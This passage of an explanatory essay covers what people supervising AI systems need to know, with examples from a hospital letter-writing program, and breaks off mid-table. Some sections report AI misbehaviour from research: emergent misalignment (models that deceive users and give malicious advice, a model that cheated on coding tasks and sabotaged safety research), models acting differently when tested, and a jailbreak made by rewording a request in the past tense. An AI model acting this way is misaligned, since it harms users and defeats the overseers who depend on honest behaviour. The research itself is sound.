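# The competence needed to supervise AI systems that cannot be fully evaluated or constrained

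## What supervising an AI system involves, and why testing and restrictions fall short

Supervising an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A radiologist who overrides a scan-reading program is supervising it, as is a recruiter who checks a program's ranking of job applicants for unfairness. Researchers and lawmakers usually call this human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

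Someone supervising an AI system might need AI literacy, which is general knowledge of what AI systems are, what they can do and how they fail, not tied to any one system or profession. They might instead need skill in the work the system is doing, in testing, in computer security, or in several of these at once. What they need depends largely on the purpose of supervision, which is mainly to deal with the risks that other safeguards leave. Developers cannot test current general-purpose systems until no failure remains undiscovered, or restrict them until no failure can do harm. If they could do either, a supervisor would have little to do.

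### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight, developed in a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give someone the role, train that person and make room for the work.

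Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define supervision more narrowly. Their supervisor is ready and able to step in but is not a necessary part of every decision. On this view, a doctor who must sign every letter is one of the decision-makers, and supervises only whatever else they oversee. Gaube and colleagues hold that one person can be both user and supervisor at the same time. Their broader definition is more useful for questions of competence, because the doctor has to catch the same errors under either definition.

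A hospital might use a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text, to draft letters to patients' family doctors. The program reads the patient's record and consultation notes and writes a draft, which a hospital doctor checks and signs. One draft gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, whether the doctor catches the error depends on three preconditions for monitoring. First, the information has to be available. If the screen shows the draft but hides the prescription, the doctor cannot spot the mistake from the screen alone. Second, the doctor has to notice the discrepancy, perhaps at the end of a long clinic and in the ninth line of a fluent page. Third, the doctor has to interpret it correctly, since a dose that differs from last month's may be an error or a colleague's deliberate change. The framework treats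 monitoring as signal detection, in which supervisors gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. The result therefore depends on how much they want to avoid a false alarm, as well as on their eyesight and knowledge.

To intervene, a supervisor must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination. There must also be a feasible action, meaning one that addresses the risk and takes no more time or effort than the circumstances allow. The doctor can correct one dose in seconds. But if the program has been getting this drug wrong for a week, correcting one letter is a poor response, and the doctor may have no power to suspend the program or recall the letters already sent.

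Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of supervision by how demanding they are. At the least demanding level, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. It is harder to find errors in a system that appears to be running normally. The hardest task is to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, reliably enough that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Supervisors can also cause harm by "correcting" a dose that was right.

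### What competence can and cannot supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the same purpose, the reduction of risk, and ask what must be true of a person who reliably achieves it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are open and what each would lead to.
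- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A person whose attention has drifted away during hours of uneventful watching lacks it.
- **Fitting intentions** are present when the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other people whom the system affects.

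Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as a means of meeting the conditions, though they doubt that anyone could be effective without it. How much it contributes varies a good deal between conditions.

Competence mostly contributes to epistemic access. Subject expertise, or skill in the work the AI system is doing, lets a doctor see that a dose is wrong, and practice on known system errors can make people better at finding such errors later. Competence also contributes to causal power, because a supervisor has to know which action will work, but somebody else has to grant the authority and build the stop button. Time pressure can undo both conditions, since an expert who has four seconds for each letter doesn't know what is in it and has little chance to change it.

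Training can only partly improve self-control. People can learn to recognise when their attention is slipping, but the employer decides how long the shift is and how dull the task is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, also threatens self-control, and Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with systems that perform well. When a program is nearly always right, it is usually reasonable for supervisors to attend to something else, but they may then miss one of its rare errors.

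Whether supervisors have fitting intentions depends heavily on their incentives. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair rankings. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and training cannot reconcile them. Accountability may make supervisors more attentive because they expect to have to justify their decisions, but if they must file a report after each override, they may stop overriding the system.

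These links between working conditions and effectiveness rest mostly on reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues call for empirical work on them. Even so, a hospital that finds its doctors missing wrong doses cannot conclude that the doctors need more training. They may instead need the prescription on the same screen as the draft, or fewer letters an hour. Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A doctor who has no means of stopping the program is therefore not responsible for failing to stop it, whatever their job title.

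### Explaining, predicting, evaluating and constraining

Even when supervisors have enough authority and time and the right incentives, "understanding the system" can mean several different abilities. Explaining a system means describing how it works. Predicting it means saying beforehand how it will behave on a given input or kind of task. Evaluating it means judging whether an output, or the system as a whole, is good enough. Constraining it means limiting what it can do, whatever it outputs or attempts. In the hospital, these abilities may belong to four different people, though people sometimes speak as if anyone who can explain a system can also do the other three.

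An engineer who builds language models can explain how the program computes each word from the words before it, and how training set the billions of numbers it uses. But the engineer may be unable to predict which letters will contain errors, would not recognise a wrong dose, and has no access to the hospital's network.

A secretary who has handled the drafts for a year can predict some of the failures. Doctors keep sending back letters about patients whose records contain two medication lists, so the secretary expects trouble whenever such a record comes up. But the secretary cannot explain why the program fails on these records or judge whether a particular draft is one of the bad ones.

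The consultant who saw the patient chose the dose, so they can evaluate the draft at a glance without any knowledge of language models. But the consultant learns little about the program as a whole this way, since twenty good letters in a row are weak evidence about the next thousand.

Finally, the network administrator can constrain the program by giving it read-only access to the records and blocking it from sending anything. The program then cannot alter a prescription or send a letter by itself, even if the administrator knows no medicine and could not explain what a language model is.

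Gaube and colleagues suggest a similar division when they have developers check technical functions against benchmarks (standardised tests) while subject experts judge outputs.

### Why evaluation stays incomplete

A tester can check a payroll program by going through its tax rules one at a time, because a programmer wrote them, but a language model has no such list of rules. Developers choose a training objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and the model's behaviour results from training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that these objectives capture only part of what developers intend, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust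 assurances of that kind for general-purpose AI.

A tester also cannot list every possible input. The letter-writing program may receive any combination of illnesses, drugs, abbreviations and typing errors, and small differences can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

The same prompt, the text that a model responds to, can also produce a good output once and a bad one the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested several models on each prompt three times. No failures appeared in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. The failures were concentrated in a small group of prompts, some of which failed all three times. One model had a mean failure rate of about 32%, yet it had no failures on roughly two-thirds of the prompts.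 A tester who tried only a few prompts from that two-thirds would have seen no failures.

Good test scores also do not always mean that a model will perform well in use. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness), so their behavior in tests may not reflect how they behave in use.

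An AI system can also change after it has been evaluated. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, traces complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes in the product around the model. Even a careful evaluation in February would not have covered the product as changed. One change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credits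 its users' reports with revealing the problems.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that none of these difficulties arose, and that the only question was how many tests to run. Let *p* be the probability that the program writes a faulty letter, and let a tester check *n* letters and find no fault in any of them. If the letters are independent of one another, a record as clean as this has the probability

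(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no participant in a drug trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. If a model has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, Kaur's exact calculation shows that it takes about 2,995 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%.

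For a letter-writing program in use across a whole country, at 100,000 letters a day, the rule gives these figures:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty letters a day compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The true number may be far lower than the one in the last column, or even zero, but the record alone is not enough to determine it. Each tenfold improvement in the bound requires ten times as many tests, and somebody competent has to read every letter. At one minute each, reading 300,000 letters takes 5,000 hours.

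Actual test sets are nowhere near that size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put them typically at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 times would get through a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts without a single failure 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 times would do so 95% of the time. Kaur does not dismiss testing. For failures as common as 1 in 100, 299 trials without a failure meet the same 5% standard, and most of the eight test sets in Kaur's survey are large enough for that. Rarer failures are more likely to be missed, and in medicine one of them could kill someone.

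The calculation rests on assumptions, and in practice most departures from them make the bound too optimistic. One assumption is that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary them, and variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation among them. If the 3,000 letters consist of 120 invented patients with 25 variants each, and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The tester then has the equivalent of about 880 independent letters, and the bound rises from 100 faulty letters a day to about 340. Kaur cautions that this correction is only a first approximation, but ignoring the correlation certainly makes the bound too low.

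The tests must also represent real use. If all the test letters were about adults and the hospital then opens a children's ward, the clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in that ward. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries represent only ordinary use. The test prompts may resemble real attacks much more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

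The test results also depend on the person who scores them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were in any study that recorded no harms. If a reader misses half of all wrong doses at random, the bound is in effect 6/*n*, or 200 faulty letters a day after 3,000 clean tests. The statistics therefore do not remove the need for subject expertise, because someone still has to be able to recognize a wrong dose on sight in each of the 3,000 tests.

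### Why restriction stays incomplete

A hospital that cannot rule out failures by testing might try to make them harmless by restricting what the program can do. Restriction has the advantage of not requiring anyone to foresee the failure. A program with read-only access cannot alter a prescription, even when it receives an input that no tester thought of.

But read-only access does not prevent the harm in the example, a wrong dose in a letter, because any program that can write the dose can get it wrong. The administrator could bar the program from mentioning drugs, but then the doctor would have to write the most important paragraph by hand. If the administrator cut off its access to the records altogether, the program could not draft the letter. The program needs some access and discretion to be useful, and both make errors possible. A restriction can remove whole classes of harm, usually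 by making the program less useful, but it cannot remove those closest to the program's purpose without defeating that purpose.

The conflict is sharper with an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with tools, such as editing files or running code, without a person directing each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. It needs permission to send messages and some latitude in deciding what is minor. The same permission would let it decline an important invitation or tell a journalist about unpublished work. The head of the group could approve every message in advance, but would then spend all day making the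 individual decisions the agent was supposed to take over. Reviewing the general pattern once a week would save time, but would be too coarse to keep the agent to the commitments that the head of the group cares about.

Baum and colleagues respond by moving much of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts. They borrow five supervisory functions from Sheridan's studies of automated machinery: planning the task, teaching the machine what to do (for an agent, configuring and instructing it), monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring becomes less practical as automation increases, so the supervisor has to rely more on rules set at the start, including rules about when the agent must stop and ask. To write these rules well, a supervisor needs some idea of what the agent will encounter and what it will do in response.

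## Knowing how a model works and predicting what it will do

A supervisor who wants to predict what an AI agent will do might ask someone who knows how it works. How useful the answer is depends on what that person knows. They may know what the developers trained the underlying model to do, how its program is designed, which texts it learned from, or what happens inside it as it answers. Another person may know none of this but have watched the model for a year.

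### What each kind of knowledge supports

Anyone who knows that a language model is first trained to predict the next word can work out why it might invent references when a doctor asks for some. References have a regular form, with surnames, a title, a journal and a year, so a model that has not retained a real one can still produce one that looks plausible. Nothing in the training objective requires the article to exist. Later training can make invented references rarer, but no one can work out by how much from the objective alone.

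A model's architecture, the design of the program that does the computing, supports a few firm predictions. A language model can take in only a limited length of text at once. If a patient's record exceeds that limit and the hospital's software drops the oldest pages, an allergy noted only on those pages cannot influence a letter the model writes. The training data support similar predictions. A model whose training text ends in March has no record of a drug's withdrawal in June, unless someone puts the notice in the prompt. These predictions are firm because they concern information the model lacks. Predicting what a model will do with the information it has is much harder.

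A model's size and type of training give some idea of its strengths. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models and found that abilities which depend on knowledge rose mostly with model size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering were better at logic and calculation and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people believe. An engineer who knew only a new model's size and type of training could describe its strengths and weaknesses fairly well, but could not pick out the faulty letters.

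Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model for patterns that accompany or cause a behaviour. This might eventually be the best way to predict individual outputs, since a pattern can be visible before the model has written anything. People can also predict behaviour from regularities they have observed, without a theory of how the model works. An example is the hospital secretary's rule that records with two medication lists cause trouble. Such rules hold as long as the program and its inputs stay much the same.

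### Classes of failure and single failures

Predicting a type of failure, such as that a model will invent some citations, takes different knowledge from predicting a specific instance, such as that the fourth citation in today's letter is invented.

Suppose a model invents 2% of its citations, each independently of the others. The probability that a document with ten citations contains at least one invented citation is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is high enough to justify a rule that somebody looks up every citation. But the best guess about any single citation is still that it is real, and a supervisor who always guesses this will be right 98% of the time and never catch an invented one.

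Forecasts about classes of tasks can be quite accurate. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given descriptions and results of other agents. The calibration error, roughly the gap between estimated and actual success rates, was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Assuming the average of the other results gave an error of 12 to 20 points.

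However, an accurate estimate of a model's average performance is little help in predicting how it will do on the next case. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known mathematics test, but that this figure is no help in judging whether it will solve a particular problem, even a plainly easy one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a problem of local reliability, in which a model may be very good on average and still have pockets of high error. Class-level knowledge is therefore most useful for arranging supervision, where people decide what to check and what the model may not do. To decide when to step in, they need knowledge of the instance or a check of the output itself.

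### Emergent misalignment

People who know how a model works can be badly surprised even by the kinds of failure it shows. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of the stronger models available, and fine-tuned it, which means they gave the finished model a small amount of extra training to adapt it. In the training examples, a user who seems to know little about programming asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. After this training, the model gave malicious advice, deceived users and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against the intentions of the people who build and use the model.

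Owain Evans, who worked on the study and directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes the study's controls in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team removed the security holes and kept the rest of the data, the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class. The effect evidently depended heavily on the assistant harming someone without their knowledge. Weaker models showed much less misalignment after training on this data, though other narrow datasets did make them misaligned.

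Evans knows of no theory that implied the result. The team also asked people to predict it, without telling them that there was a surprise, and they did not expect it. This "little survey", as Evans calls it, is weak evidence on its own. A later discovery at Anthropic is stronger evidence. The company keeps internal models that answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure dangerous capabilities. According to Evans, these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended. The company's staff knew how they had trained the models, but had been using them without realising this.

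Anthropic researchers also tested whether the effect depended on the artificial setup. They trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating, using a process close to the company's standard training. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers ran it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

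Misaligned answers are usually a minority. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research on human-like misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models on two collections of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. They asked each model eight questions from Betley and colleagues 150 times, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. Answers that scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. After the aesthetic training, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, and after the scatological training, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) were. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. A reviewer checking the two collections for malice would presumably have approved both.

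It is not certain what these rates measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) objects that a single rate depends on the judge, the cut-offs and the questions, and that models with similar rates can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Part of the original surprise may therefore come from how people built the datasets and tests. But this hardly strengthens the case for expert prediction, since specialists studying this effect misread its cause until they ran another experiment.

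Evans's partial explanation is that an assistant that is malicious about code but decent about everything else would be an odd character, rarely found in the text that models learn from, so training more easily produces one that is bad in general. This fits the result, but Evans proposed it afterwards and says it does not fully explain why some models show the effect and others do not.

Interpretability has done somewhat better here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) gave a model the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning and recorded its activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. From these they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to the different questions would be after fine-tuning. This is a fairly fine-grained forecast of behaviour from a model's internals, but it concerns an effect that researchers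 already knew to look for.

In a different kind of test, forecasters predict the result of a change they can see in full. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five recent language models the task, the current code and its score, and the exact edit, and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best over the 269 usable cases. It got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variance in outcomes (*R*² = 0.49), and it underestimated large changes by about 40%. The three strongest forecasters did worse when the code was hidden, so knowing the mechanism did help. The forecasters were AI systems and the experiments were small and used competition problems, so the results are only indirect evidence of what engineers can predict about a language model. They do suggest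 that much of a change's effect can be hard to predict even from a complete description of the change.

### How people predict from earlier answers

Most supervisors will never see any code. They predict what a model will do from what it has got right so far, much as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showing them how a model had answered another question and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

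For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to learn. Vafa and colleagues used that model to simulate people's beliefs, then compared the beliefs with the answers of eight language models. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379, while the far weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small, and the beliefs were simulated. A plausible explanation for the gap is that a capable model's good answers lead people to trust it on questions where it fails. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions, then got an almost identical question wrong.

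*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), reported a related problem. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, summarised the study as finding that larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler ones, and tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have declined to answer. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert argued that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong results.

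This seems to come from what people expect of other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT's success on them was uncorrelated with how hard people found them, but participants still expected it to fail on the problems that are hard for people. They also lowered their opinion of it more after it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes a similar "general intelligence" bias, in which people notice some of a system's strengths and weaknesses but underestimate the gap between them.

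All of these results concern models that are now old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of anecdotal examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from late 2024. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) studied how well people predict a model's preferences, rather than whether it will answer correctly. They paid people for predicting which choices GPT-4o would make for a user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

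More recent evidence is mixed, and some of it supports ordinary intuition. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 language models answered the same questions about everyday causes. People were right 71% of the time on average, and the models tended to miss the same questions that people missed. On questions like these, a supervisor who expects a model to struggle where people do will often be right.

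Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed on one, three or five tasks out of ten, either the easiest or the hardest. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where each success earned them 50 cents. More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21. Errors on easy tasks lowered bids only slightly more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest separating two questions that earlier work had treated as one: whether a tool's failures fit what people expect, and whether people can see clearly where the failures lie. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. If this is right, supervisors could cope with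 very strange failures as long as the pattern was easy to learn. The suggestion still needs a test, because the experiment did not vary how learnable the pattern was.

### Predictors built from task demands

A statistical predictor can also learn where a model fails, perhaps with fewer preconceptions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built theirs by describing tasks and models on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for grading how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or attention, from 0 to 5 or higher. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might get a 4 for reasoning about other minds and a 0 for calculation. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

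The researchers then ran each of the 15 models on these questions and plotted its success against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In their toy example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. For the actual predictions, they trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and a grade for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success.

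Two measures show how good such probabilities are. Suppose that a predictor of this kind grades 100 of the hospital's draft letters before anyone reads them:

| Predicted chance that a letter is sound | Letters | Letters that are sound | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 74 | 92.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

Calibration is how closely predicted shares match actual ones. The first group is off by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 5. The average gap, weighted by the number of letters in each group, is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 percentage points. This is the expected calibration error, which researchers usually write as 0.03.

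Discrimination is the ability to tell sound letters from faulty ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sound letter has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. The 87 sound letters and 13 faulty ones form 1,131 pairs. The sound letter has the higher prediction in 74 × 7 = 518 pairs, and 535 pairs are tied, so the AUROC is (518 + 267.5) / 1,131, or about 0.69. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

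A predictor that assigned 87% to every letter would have a calibration error of zero here and an AUROC of 0.5. It would give the correct overall rate but would not help identify which letters were faulty. The predictor in the table is of some use for both tasks, but a doctor who read only the 20 doubtful letters would find 7 of the 13 faulty ones and sign the other 6 without reading them.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01 for new questions from familiar tasks. The figures were 0.81 and 0.02 for tasks the predictor had not seen in training, and 0.75 and 0.04 for entirely new benchmarks. The drop was largest for reasoning models. The figures for new benchmarks are the most relevant to a hospital whose letters resemble no benchmark. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, gives about 88% accuracy for models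 such as GPT-4o. The research paper gives 0.88 as the AUROC for GPT-4o, which does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

*Scales++* (2025) already uses the method's rubrics to choose small but informative sets of test questions. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, acknowledges that it built the first version before much more powerful models and agents arrived. The method's success with a question-answering model is therefore weak evidence that it would work for an agent that spends hours using tools.

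Asking the model how likely it is to succeed would be simpler, but the answers tend to be too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 programming tasks, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The problem is worse on harder tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own ability with their actual accuracy. The GPT model's ratings were almost exactly right on standard tasks but 43 percentage points too high on hard ones.

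### Supervision without an understanding of the mechanism

A supervisor can predict some of a model's failures without understanding its mechanism. The random forest predicts single successes well on familiar tasks, although it contains nothing about a model's architecture or internal workings, and the secretary with the rule about medication lists does something similar on a small scale. A supervisor may not even need to predict failures, since the consultant who knows the right dose can correct a letter without having predicted anything. The argument that nobody can supervise what they do not understand therefore fails as it stands, because it assumes that supervisors must be able to predict failures and that only someone who understands the mechanism can do so.

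But experience does not automatically make people good at prediction. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used generative AI more predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each decision whether it had succeeded. People were better at one colour-coded set of problems and the AI at the other. Afterwards, 34% of participants still gave both sets to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", without a name or other human features, only 15% did so, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%. The secretary is in a better position than most of these people, because the work is always the same kind and the doctors send back the bad letters with the errors marked. A person who uses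 a chatbot for everything and seldom learns which answers were wrong may gain confidence without gaining much accuracy.

What people learn from using a model also applies mainly to the tasks they used it for. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model that predicts one variable in a dataset well often does not predict another variable in the same dataset as well. A year of experience with a model's letters about adult patients may be a poor guide to how well it will write discharge summaries, even for the same patients.

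An update can make the secretary's experience out of date. Suppose the supplier replaces the model, and the new one handles double medication lists correctly but leaves out a warning in 1 letter in 100. The secretary will keep checking the letters with double lists, where the errors used to be. Even if every faulty letter were returned, by the rule of three it would take about 300 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing the new fault at least once, and one case would not be enough to show a pattern. Fewer of these letters will be returned, because a missing warning is easier to overlook than a wrong dose. An update also makes the statistical predictor out of date, so its developers have to run the new model on their questions and retrain the predictor.

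An engineer may be unable to say what the new model will get wrong but, unlike the secretary, can find out whether the supplier changed the model, the instructions around it or the length of record it receives, and can suggest what to retest in each case. Given the emergent misalignment experiments, a careful engineer would also not assume that fine-tuning on a narrow set of letters affects only letters. The secretary needs to hear about the update before it happens, and the hospital needs somebody to read a full sample of the new letters, including the kinds that used to cause no trouble.

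## What general AI literacy achieves

A hospital can send all its doctors on an AI literacy course, though it cannot turn them all into engineers and few of them have the secretary's year of experience with the program's letters. AI literacy is probably the cheapest kind of competence to teach to a large staff, and the EU's AI Act mentions it by name. It is hard to establish whether it makes people better supervisors, partly because researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own.

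### What AI literacy contains

Many accounts start from Duri Long and Brian Magerko's 2020 framework. As Hossain (2026) summarises it in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, it defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people understand how AI works, evaluate it critically, and communicate and work with it effectively. Ng and colleagues (2021) list four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with its ethical issues. Allen and Kendeou's 2024 framework for education has six: knowledge, evaluation, collaboration, contextualisation, autonomy and ethics.

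Most of this is general knowledge about AI systems. It would help a doctor explain roughly how the letter-writing program works and predict some classes of failure, such as invented citations. None of the headings concerns constraining a system. Every framework includes evaluation, but a general course can teach only part of it. A doctor could learn there to compare each dose in a draft with the prescription, but judging which dose is right for a patient with failing kidneys requires medical knowledge that the course cannot teach.

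### Self-ratings and performance tests

The Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) is a questionnaire in which people rate their own ability on 31 items covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

A performance test consists of questions or tasks with known answers. A question might be why a language model invents references. A task might be for a doctor to check 20 draft letters, four of which contain known errors. The examiner would count how many of the four the doctor finds and how many of the 16 sound letters the doctor wrongly corrects. The question and the task measure different things, since someone can correctly explain why models invent references and still sign a letter that contains one.

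Someone who knows little about AI may not know enough to realize it, as Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, which used the SNAIL. Self-ratings are therefore least reliable for the people an employer most needs to identify. The paper's results also suggest that self-ratings do not clearly separate two abilities that a supervisor needs to distinguish. Ratings for critical appraisal and practical application correlated at 0.81 in one study and 0.83 in another. People who thought they were good at using AI mostly thought they were good at judging it too, although a person can become a fluent user without learning where the system goes wrong.

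### Self-rated literacy and overconfidence

Fernandes and colleagues studied whether people who work with AI can judge how well they have done. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to send ChatGPT-4o at least one message about each. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. The second study had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without, and offered them extra money for an accurate estimate.

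| Group | People | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
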